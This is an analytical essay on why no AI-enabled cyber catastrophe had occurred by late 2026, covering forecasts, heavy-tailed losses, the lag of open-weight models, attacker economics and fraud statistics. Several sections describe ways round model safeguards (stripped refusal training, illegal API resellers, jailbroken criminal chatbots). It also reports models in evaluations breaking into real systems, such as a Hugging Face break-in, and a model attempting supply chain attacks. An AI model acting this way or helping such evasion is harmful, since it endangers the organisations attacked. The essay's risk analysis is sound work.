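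Many of the forecasters who took the danger seriously did not expect a disaster in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Cyberattacks were among the causes respondents mentioned most often. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. But both groups put only a quarter of that probability before about 2031, which makes the chance in any one of the coming years a few per cent. People with those views have almost no reason to revise them after eight months without a catastrophe.

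The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a forecasting contest on the narrower question of whether a state-linked attack with substantial AI involvement would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no such attack took place. That outcome was only 1.04 times as likely under a forecast of 0% as under the crowd's forecast.

### Why a surge is easier to test

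Ordinary attacks are frequent, so a month of good counts can provide more evidence than years without a catastrophe. Suppose investigators recognise 10% of AI-assisted attacks and identify 10 in a month. If about 100 attacks took place, they should expect to identify about 10, and the Poisson probability of identifying exactly 10 is 12.5%. If about 200 took place, they should expect about 20, and the probability of exactly 10 is 0.58%. The count favours 100 attacks over 200 by more than 21 to 1, which is stronger evidence than five years without a catastrophe.

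But this calculation assumes that 10% of attacks are recognised. If the share fell to 5%, 200 attacks would produce about 10 recognised cases, as 100 attacks would at 10%, and the count would favour neither number. Even if we are only unsure about the share, and think 10% and 5% equally likely, the factor favouring 100 attacks over 200 shrinks from more than 21 to about 1.1.

Sober discusses a version of this problem that goes back to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone who catches only large fish can't conclude that the lake has no small ones if small fish could have slipped through the net. Similarly, a flat count of AI-assisted attacks in 2025 can't show that the attacks didn't increase, because nobody knows how many went undetected.

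Japan's breach reports avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone recognising that AI was involved. But the Poisson formula doesn't suit them, because it assumes that events are independent, and one attack on a shared supplier can produce hundreds of reports at once. The formula would therefore give a far too large Bayes factor for October's fivefold jump.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Another reason it is hard to learn about catastrophes from short records is that cyber losses are heavy-tailed. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one in which the probability of very large values falls more slowly than an exponential curve. In practice, a few rare events can account for most of the damage. Four worms or viruses from 2000 to 2004 make up about 61% of the total inflation-adjusted loss from the 24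 events on Johansmeyer's list.

Researchers have found this pattern in several kinds of data. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. They found that the probability of a breach of at least size V is proportional to 1/V^0.7 for large breaches. Breaches at least ten times as large are therefore only about five times as rare. The exponent was similar for organisations of different types and sizes.

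When the exponent is below 1, the average loss per event never settles, because eventually an event large enough to pull it up again occurs. Under the law that Maillart and Sornette found, doubling the length of the record multiplies the expected total by about 2.7 rather than 2. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports that monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 were also largely of this "infinite mean" type, across business sectors and kinds of risk. No real loss can be infinite, so the pattern must break down at some size, but within the range it covers, a short record will usually make the long-run danger look smaller than it is.

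The best estimate for catastrophes comes from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. Too few events have exceeded $1 billion to fit a curve to them, so they added smaller ones that had also hit more than one organisation. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 of these "cyber kittens" and four events above $1 billion. They measured each event by its number of victims because claims record what was insured, not the full damage.

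One study found that a cyber event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Over the long run, events in each tenfold size range therefore cause nearly twice as much total damage as those in the range below. The study estimates that an event the size of MOVEit, a 2023 mass data theft that cost about $1 billion, happens every 4 years on average, one ten times as large every 28 years, and one a hundred times as large every 206 years.

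These estimates are very uncertain. The 28-year figure has a standard deviation of 40 years, and the 206-year figure has one of 621 years. Two other curves fit the data about as well, and both imply that the very largest events are rarer. But several months without a major attack would be normal under any of these estimates. If an attack of NotPetya's size comes once in 28 years, about 98 of every 100 eight-month periods will contain none.

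AI could therefore make catastrophes much more frequent without anyone being able to tell from catastrophes alone. Suppose it had doubled the rate, from one in 28 years to one in 14. It would take about 64 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the old rate by 10 to 1. Counting smaller events would test for a doubling far sooner. Henderson and colleagues found roughly 30 a year, so eight months should produce about 20 at the old rate and 40 at double the rate. Observing 20 would favour the old rate by more than 400 to 1.

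This only helps if small and large events become more common together, as Henderson and colleagues assume when they treat them as parts of one distribution. AI might break that link. Cheap agents could multiply small break-ins without increasing the number of self-spreading worms. A surge in break-ins would then be a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. A model that wrote elite exploits for a handful of skilled groups could instead increase the number of worms without adding many small break-ins.

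### A calmer reading of the same losses

Johansmeyer finds his data reassuring. About 82% of the losses date from 1998 to 2004, and he suggests that the internet has become more secure as it has matured and that 2017 now looks like the extreme case. In an earlier article, *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* (Irregular Warfare Initiative), he complained that NotPetya's fame had distorted the subject. NotPetya's inflation-adjusted cost was about 30% below the average for the 21 catastrophes he had identified by then, and ordinary hurricanes and hailstorms do more damage.

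With heavy-tailed losses, neither the average nor the worst recent year is a safe upper limit. The decline in catastrophes is harder to attribute to chance. Of the ten events on the 2026 list that cost more than $10 billion in 2025 dollars, nine happened between 2000 and 2008. A steady rate would rarely produce such a cluster, so either catastrophes became less common or the early figures are too high. The figures may well be too high, since many come from a single firm, mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear, and others come from popular lists of the worst viruses.

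If the decline is real, its cause matters more than its size. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly launched worms from 1998 to 2005, until better security made this too difficult for most of them. States have carried out the major attacks since then. If their account is right, the long quiet period after 2008 depended on a skill barrier that AI may now be lowering.

### Whether any evidence could count against the warnings

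A sceptic may object that these calculations make the warnings impossible to refute. If eight months without a catastrophe prove little, the people who gave the warnings can always ask for a few more. Lawson similarly complains that news reports treat an imagined catastrophe as evidence of the threat.

But eight months without a catastrophe already count against the most extreme warnings. If we expected five catastrophes a year, the chance of seeing none in eight months would be only 3.6%, so the evidence favours the sceptic's view over that forecast by about 27 to 1. Only warnings that never implied a catastrophe by now remain plausible.

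Longer records can also refute more moderate claims. Someone who forecast 0.5 catastrophes a year from 2009 to 2025 should have expected eight or nine, but Johansmeyer's list has one. That result is about 200 times more likely under a sceptic's forecast of 0.05 a year. Lawson is therefore right that the old predictions did badly, at least if they implied a rate close to 0.5 a year.

The arithmetic can look biased towards the warnings. Under the illustrative rates, eight months without a catastrophe would lower someone's confidence from 50% to 43%, whereas at least one catastrophe would have raised it to about 90%, because a catastrophe was unlikely on either view. But the small drop was more likely than the large rise, and weighted by their probabilities the two cancel out exactly, so anyone who expects their confidence to rise on average has miscalculated.

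The objection does hold against warnings too vague to score, such as the Five Eyes' statement in June. Forecasters who issue such warnings haven't earned credit if a catastrophe later happens, because they wouldn't have lost any if it hadn't.

A dated forecast is much easier to score. Lawson criticises one in which AI companies expected a major attack within 6 to 12 months of October 2026. Suppose "expected" means an 80% chance by October 2027, and take the sceptic's rate of 0.05 again. By early December 2026, the absence of such an attack favoured the sceptic over the companies by a factor of only about 1.3. If there is still no such attack by October 2027, the factor will be nearly 5, and someone who began with even odds should give the companies' view a probability of about 17%.

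## Whether safeguards and restricted access kept capable models from attackers

Another possible reason no catastrophe has occurred is that attackers never had the models that earned the high scores. Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to find the limit of what it can do. AISI did this for Zero Energy and warned that the results don't apply to the models as the public gets them. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, as Constantin reports, before OpenAI released the model.

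Attackers can use a closed model that blocks many of their requests or an open-weight model that scores lower, but they can't get the most restricted models at all. If this explains why there has been no major AI-enabled cyber catastrophe, the benchmark scores are accurate and the danger is real, but it depends on a model of that quality reaching people who would misuse it.

### What stood between attackers and the best models

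Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* describes how Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to critical industry partners. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure important software that it announced with the model in April 2026. This kept one model away from criminals, but other companies soon had similar models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, an AISI attack simulation. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview (infosecge, 2026). Epoch AI later judged Mythos Preview the stronger of the two, but by July four publicly available closed models had finished the simulation. From the spring onwards, restricted release by itself therefore does little to explain what held attackers back, which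 must have been mostly the safeguards on models that anyone could pay to use.

Some companies combine the two approaches. On 7 May OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, to a wider group of vetted professionals. Outsiders can't easily judge how well such vetting works, because a failure would become known only if someone traced an attack to a vetted account.

Anthropic used a different approach for Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model it launched for general use on 9 June. According to its launch announcement, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to an October Lawfare analysis of the government's licensing powers. This was the bluntest barrier, but it lasted 19 days and covered two models from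 one company, so it can't account for eight months without a catastrophe.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common way to grade safeguard failures. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* explains that the new benchmark looks at what a failure leads to, not only whether one is possible. The companies evidently expect some failures, which is sensible because a safeguard that occasionally lets through minor help may still stop an attacker from getting a working exploit. But since the grading method was still being developed in July, the industry had no agreed measure then of how much dangerous help was getting through.

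The last barrier is the account ban, which usually comes after some harm has been done. The criminal who used Claude Code in 2025 had extorted at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic reported the case. In July 2026 Lawfare described another hacker, who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Investigators at OALABS Research learned the details because someone gave them a copy of the hacker's working files, which had been found on a hijacked computer. Without them, the AI companies' part in the attacks might have stayed unknown. But both models are older and weaker than Mythos Preview, so we can't infer from this case whether the stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would have failed too.

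Incidents in the summer of 2026 also gave some idea of what happens without these barriers. Martin wrote in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real-world systems during security evaluations. At least one of those tests, the OpenAI one that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, ran with reduced safeguards, which supports the idea that safeguards matter. But in most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. An attacker doesn't need a Mythos-class model for that, so restricting access to such models wouldn't prevent it.

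### Why open-weight models provide a test

None of these barriers works on an open-weight model. Once its files are public, the developer can't monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and users can remove its refusal training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In its tests, the open models' refusals were barely an obstacle. Government review doesn't fill the gap either, because the White House's voluntary framework reportedly covers only certain closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

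Harm should therefore rise once open models become as good at hacking as the closed ones that prompted the warnings, as Epoch AI's July forecast implied. AISI had said in June that open models could soon reach the level of Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Both statements predate the autumn's attacks, so the prediction was not invented afterward to fit them.

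When to expect the rise depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI measured the lag by matching each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and comparing their release dates. It used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and several cyber ranges. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That makes the lag four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

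AISI trusts the longer figure less because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April. With a lag of four to seven months, open models should have caught up with it between early August and early November. The NCSC uses a lag of four to six months, which ends the period in early October.

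### The timing fits, but other things happened too

The NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, inside either period. It also blames the kind of model that the explanation would lead one to expect. In words that Martin quotes, attackers were combining their frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software sends requests to a model, and an illegal reseller sells access to somebody else's.)

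This success is less impressive than it first appears, because a period of three or four months is easy to hit by chance. If open models had nothing to do with the rise, and it was equally likely to begin in any month from May to December, it would still have had a 50% chance of beginning between August and November. Even if the safeguards explanation had guaranteed a rise in those months, the match would give a Bayes factor of only 2 in its favour, or about 2.7 with the NCSC's shorter period. The date of the rise is also a little uncertain, given what Martin reported on 3 November.

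Several other things changed at about the same time. The most important was the arrival of Artex in July, or in August according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). With either date, we would expect a rise in September if attackers had lacked only the framework and the quality of open models had hardly mattered.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra that month. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking. If many attackers had been getting around its safeguards, that too could have caused a rise in September.

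The NCSC's mention of resellers adds a complication, because a customer who buys stolen or resold access to a closed model has already got past the account checks, and a ban will probably hit the reseller's account first. To the extent that the autumn attacks came from resold access, they would show that attackers could get around the access restrictions, but would not be evidence about whether open models had caught up. The agency gave no breakdown between the two sources.

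### The open models of the summer were well below Mythos

AISI had cautioned that the lag it measured for open models was not a forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and it did not know whether open models would repeat them on the usual schedule. Scores from the second half of 2026 suggest that open models fell behind that schedule.

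The strongest candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make available for download by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the best American models. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The most serious result, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target.

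| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws exploited to arbitrary code execution | Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Best US models, safeguards off | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, compared with 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview in April. With so few attempts, it is hard to tell the two models apart, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed once or not at all about 15% of the time. Average progress is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and close to Opus 4.6, a good model that had not set off international warnings.

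Other testers came to similar conclusions. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, though still significantly less capable than the strongest American ones. In August, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than earlier open models on long attacks. The model kept track of what it had done, recovered from failed approaches and solved challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved none. But on a harder set called FrontierCyber, it had no verified solutions because its research never led to a proven effect on the target.

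Meanwhile, closed models kept improving. Irregular reported in September that, on the same FrontierCyber tests, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and wrote an exploit that ran its own code inside the affected process. The testers had disabled a protective layer around the browser's content, so a real attack would have needed a further step. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Gooding.

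The most recent comparison, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is from November. It found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. With that lag, an open model would reach the level closed models had in April by October or November, which is soon enough to matter for the winter but too late to have started a rise in September.

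The gap in hacking also seems wider than the gap in general ability, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain few examples of that skill. If so, safeguards would both stop attackers directly and slow down the open models that attackers might turn to next.

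The idea that safeguards and restricted access explain why open models lag in hacking is attractive but so far only a conjecture. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot had little time to learn from it, though it could have used older Claude models. Open models may also lag in hacking because their developers care more about other skills.

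### What the attackers were actually running

Attackers don't seem to have been using even the best open models. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that Artex can connect to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and other models. But it says Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers had examined, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributes this to the models' balance of ability and price and their lack of visible guardrails.

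AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to try thousands of organisations might choose DeepSeek on price alone. The FBI's point about guardrails supports the safeguards explanation more, because it suggests that refusals push attackers towards other models. But price and refusals would both lead attackers to the same choice, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

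The release date of DeepSeek's V4-Pro is also a problem for the safeguards explanation. AISI had picked V4-Pro as a candidate for the best open model, and it performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.5. It was five months newer than Opus 4.5, so it must have come out in about April. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never been among the leading models for hacking. If the autumn attacks used models of roughly this standard, and attackers could have had one since the spring, the models alone don't explain why attacks didn't rise until September. The release of Artex explains the delay better.

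The model still matters, because a framework is useless without one. When a model gets stuck on a range, AISI can't always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A framework may help with the second problem, as ARTEMIS seems to have done for GPT-5 in the university trial. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues on these grounds that testing a model alone understates the risk, and that tests should cover the model together with its software, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in selling defences against such systems, but the argument is sound. It implies that open models didn't "catch up" in any single month, because an open model with a good framework may do more damage than a better model without one.

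The NCSC's description adds to the doubt, because the agents used hacking tools that a typical attacker could already get. The same post also credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", which could mean that they made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The FBI goes further, saying that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. If so, novices have gained abilities that experienced attackers already had. But neither agency describes attacks that needed the skills that made Mythos Preview alarming, which are the skills the restrictions were meant to keep from attackers.

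The safeguards explanation is therefore rather weak for ordinary attacks. Attackers launched the autumn's wave mostly with cheap models whose abilities had been on the market for months, and restricting access to the best models did not prevent it. The wave would probably have been larger or more inventive if Mythos Preview had been free to download in April, but no one has found a way to measure this.

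### The explanation is stronger for catastrophes

The worst computer worms, however, depend on what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits. Kimi K3 failed to produce arbitrary code execution from any of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the best closed models managed it for about half. So the models that criminals could run freely in the summer fell short in the skill that another worm like NotPetya would be most likely to need.

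The damage from the known Artex campaigns is consistent with this. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions, for instance, exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. That is serious for those people, but far less severe than the destruction described in the strongest warnings.

Even here, safeguards are only one possible explanation. The record would look the same if nobody with access to a strong model wanted to cause mass destruction, or if eight months were too short. Restricted access also doesn't stop a government that has its own models or skilled hackers. The explanation does have some support, since safeguards and access restrictions were in place in 2026 and no published case shows an attacker using an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos Preview.

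That barrier is expected to be temporary. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned in its 1 December post against reading the Zero Energy results "as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only the organisations that respond in time.

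OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the second half of November. If open models follow at AISI's lag of four to seven months, they will reach its level between March and June 2027. The NCSC says comparable hacking ability will probably arrive in open models sometime in 2027. This looser estimate is wiser because it is still uncertain whether open models have reproduced even the jump of April 2026. Once they match GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone with enough computing power will be able to run such a model without safeguards.

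## Whether attackers had reason to change their methods

The autumn's attackers mostly ran cheap models and ordinary hacking tools, which suggests another reason why attacks weren't more inventive. Most attackers may never have needed the skills that hacking tests reward, because stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched flaws already get them into enough organisations. According to CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in logins and accounts played a material part in almost 90% of the cases it investigated.

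This is Saxe's view that attackers take the easiest route to the result they want. Comparing the effort each route takes makes it easier to see when the view holds and what would make it fail.

### The attacker's sums

Attackers have reason to switch to a new method when it earns more per hour of work and per dollar spent than their current one, after accounting for setup and the added risk of being caught or cheated. A benchmark score is mainly evidence of how often the new method would succeed, which is only one factor in that comparison.

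Suppose a gang extorts $20,000 from each company that pays. For each target, it spends $50 on stolen passwords and an hour trying them. Each company that pays takes another 25 hours, mostly for negotiating and laundering the money. The gang could instead have an AI model write new exploits at $200 per target, slightly more than the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra solve on Zero Energy. Or it could keep using stolen passwords and spend $5 per target on an AI agent to try them. All these numbers and the monthly figures below are invented.

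| | Passwords, by hand | AI-written exploits | Passwords, by AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Victims that pay | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Income | $80,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Running costs | $5,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| Set-up and added risk | $0 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $75,000 | $70,000 | $148,000 |
| Hours of work | 200 | 205 | 220 |
| Profit per hour | $375 | $341 | $673 |
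| Profit per dollar spent | $15.00 | $2.33 | $12.33 |

The exploits succeed more often than the passwords, but the gang would still be right to ignore them. It would probably use the agent to attack twice as many companies with passwords. The agent lowers profit per dollar a little but raises profit per hour by about 80%, and a small gang is more likely to run short of time than of money for passwords.

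Safeguards also affect whether switching to AI is worthwhile for an attacker. If a model refuses a request, the attacker has to spend time getting around the refusal or pay for another model. It is therefore hard to tell whether attackers had little reason to change their methods or were deterred by safeguards, because an attacker who finds AI "not worth the trouble" may have reached that view because of the safeguards.

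Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a method for testing models around a similar idea. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they divide an attack into phases and identify which ones take attackers the most time, effort and expertise. They argue that the main danger is AI making a hard phase much easier, such as finding a zero-day, which can take experts months. Making an easy phase easier would matter less. By that reasoning, a high exploit-writing score is alarming mainly when attackers' plans depend on new exploits.

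### What attackers have asked AI to do

Rodriguez and colleagues started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. In their examples, which cover every phase of an attack, attackers used AI to look up published vulnerabilities, research defence organisations, write more persuasive business emails, add encryption to existing malware and automate the theft of data from Gmail accounts they had already broken into. Most of these tasks were already familiar to attackers, and the researchers concluded that AI was helping them work faster and at larger scale rather than giving them new kinds of attack.

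But the catalogue can't show that attackers had no use for new exploits. The models of the time could hardly write them, so an attacker who asked for one in early 2025 would soon have stopped asking. When the researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges, it solved 12, including none of the 12 hardest. It solved only about 6% of the challenges that tested exploiting vulnerabilities, but 40% of those that tested avoiding detection. The catalogue also lists what people attempted without recording whether the AI helped them.

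The better result was on avoiding detection, which the researchers thought existing tests covered too little. An attacker who already has plenty of passwords may gain more from staying hidden than from a new way in. If so, tests that focus on exploits could miss the improvement most useful to such attackers.

Criminals' conversations give more direct evidence of their reasons. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related forum threads from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. They sorted the threads by computer and read more than 3,000 closely. They found plenty of interest in AI but no credible account of anyone using it to find a new vulnerability. Beginners gained little from coding assistants, since they could buy a ready-made script or download an older one for free. Skilled programmers used chatbots much as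 they had used search engines and reference sheets, to fix errors and save typing. One forum user criticized another for wasting a lot of computing power on a fairly simple task.

AI was more useful to people running low-profit schemes that depend on volume. They used it to fill websites with text for advertising money, run social media bots, write e-books and keep up conversations in romance scams. These businesses had been automated for years, so AI fitted into them easily. Hughes and colleagues think technical skill rarely limited criminal businesses. Success depends more on administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. In the example above, a better exploit would not reduce the half of its hours that the gang spends on victims who have already agreed to pay.

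A second forum study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, covered a shorter period and reached a similar conclusion. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) examined 163 conversations on 21 forums from January to July 2025 and judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with more promise in fraud than in malware. Forum users also described drawbacks that no benchmark measures. Some believed that OpenAI and Anthropic passed information to the police, and others feared that AI tools sold by fellow criminals gave the seller hidden access. Many of those tools were jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots, or scams. Rapid7, a security company, likewise describes the criminal AI market of 2026 as volatile and full of hype, though it considers the demand real.

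Both studies could miss a profitable new method, because anyone who has one has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues used forums that anyone can join, where the most capable groups may not talk. Dupont and colleagues included forums that vet their members, but they note that some participants were probably security analysts posing as criminals. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were bringing large gains, guides and services built on it would have appeared for sale, as they did after earlier innovations. That argument is persuasive for ordinary crime but less so for a small group with a valuable exploit, because the group would earn more by using the exploit than by writing a guide.

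The finding that beginners gain little also has exceptions. GI-TOC, a research organisation that studies organised crime, points to FunkSec, a group with apparently limited technical skill that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware gang in 2024. The security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of FunkSec's code. AI helped the group enter an established business, but it did not make the group's ransomware good. CSIS reports that this ransomware and another variant shared encryption flaws typical of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

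CSIS expects mid-level groups, which know enough to spot a model's mistakes but previously lacked the staff to work at scale, to gain the most. Top-level groups have less to gain. For example, the Russian group APT28 built a language model into its LAMEHUG malware to help collect information, but CrowdStrike saw no meaningful improvement in the malware's effectiveness.

### North Korea's remote workers

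The most thorough use of AI that CSIS describes involves hardly any hacking. A North Korean group that Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet places its people in remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. The operators use AI to alter photographs for invented applicants, disguise their faces in video interviews and manage messages across several accounts. Once hired, they use coding assistants to do the work, so one person can hold three or four jobs at once. OpenAI has confirmed that operatives used its models to prepare for interviews and complete coding assignments.

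In this scheme the employer hands over the login details and pays a salary. The operators would therefore gain very little from a model that could break into the same network from outside, but one that makes an applicant look and sound convincing helps them at every stage. The FBI's figures suggest that other victims have met the same method. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported losses from employment fraud involving AI came to almost $13 million in 2025, and the FBI says the sum is small because the offenders aim to get into company networks instead of collecting payments.

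The North Korean scheme's earnings are harder to estimate. CSIS credits it with about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but that figure appears to be a total for North Korean cryptocurrency theft, most of which is unrelated to salaries. The case is good evidence of how one well-organised group uses AI, but not of how much AI adds to its income.

### Did cheap AI text and voice bring more fraud?

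Reported cybercrime losses rose sharply in 2025, although Saxe argued that the predicted flood of AI fraud had largely failed to arrive. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reached almost $20.9 billion, up 26% from the previous year, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The increase alone, about $4.3 billion, was slightly more than all the losses reported in 2020.

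Growth was even faster before that, averaging about 41% a year from 2020 to 2024, so the totals alone can't show whether AI caused a surge.

2025 was the first year for which the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The table combines IC3's totals for each type of crime with the AI figures reported by PPC Land.

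| Type of crime, 2025 | Total losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
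| Employment fraud | $363 million | Almost $13 million | Almost 4% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money. Fluent AI text should help this crime more than almost any other, yet only 1% of its losses came from complaints that mentioned AI. The most likely reason is that the FBI applies the AI label only if the person complaining mentions AI. Someone who sees a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment may later realise that AI made it, but a well-written email looks the same whether a person or AI wrote it. The share of losses linked to AI therefore depends partly on how easily victims recognise AI, and the FBI thinks many victims fail to recognise it.

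This makes the AI count almost useless for explaining the rise. If AI caused all of the $893 million and no other losses, it would account for about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase. If victims recognised only a fifth of AI-assisted fraud, the true amount would be roughly as large as the whole increase. But some of those victims would still have lost their money if the scammers had written the messages by hand. The FBI also didn't use the label in 2024, so nobody can say how fast AI-related losses grew.

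Other causes could also have produced much of the rise. Losses involving cryptocurrency grew 22% to $11.4 billion, an increase equal to nearly half of the overall rise. PPC Land reports that the FBI links much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud to criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work as scammers. A compound that pays its workers nothing would save less than an ordinary business by replacing them with a chatbot, though it might use one to translate or to reach more victims. Losses among people aged 60 and over grew 59% to $7.7 billion, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the overall rise. Better AI impersonation could have contributed to that increase, but so could the spread of cryptocurrency among older savers. These categories overlap, since an older victim can lose cryptocurrency to a compound that uses AI.

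The totals also don't show that AI is unimportant to fraud, since fraudsters could be using it widely without taking much more as a group. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. That would not multiply losses by 4.5, because after a click the criminals still have to get the money and move it. More convincing scams may also compete for the same victims. Hughes and colleagues found romance scammers complaining that automated messages had made people more suspicious and that some targets now preferred to talk to chatbots.

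A better test would compare similar gangs with and without AI. Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence of this kind from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that suggests AI tools make scams significantly larger and more profitable. They caution that this may describe only a small group of innovators. The gangs that were already most successful may also have been the first to buy the tools.

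Saxe's claim is therefore wrong if it means that fraud did not surge, and unproven if it means that AI had little to do with the surge. Neither version has much bearing on the skills measured in hacking tests, because most of the FBI total comes from persuading people to hand over money. Reported ransomware losses were only $32 million, and data breaches at organisations cost another $435 million, although many companies never tell the FBI what an attack cost them. The fraud figures show how much money criminals can make without writing an exploit.

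### Old methods at a lower price

If attackers are content with their methods, we should expect few novel attacks whether or not AI could carry them out. The absence of such attacks by ordinary criminals is therefore weak evidence that the models are incapable of them. Contentment would be a much weaker explanation for a lack of growth in the number of attacks, because AI can also make phishing, password theft and the use of known flaws cheaper. That gives the gang in the example a strong reason to double its targets, even though it has no reason to buy exploits.

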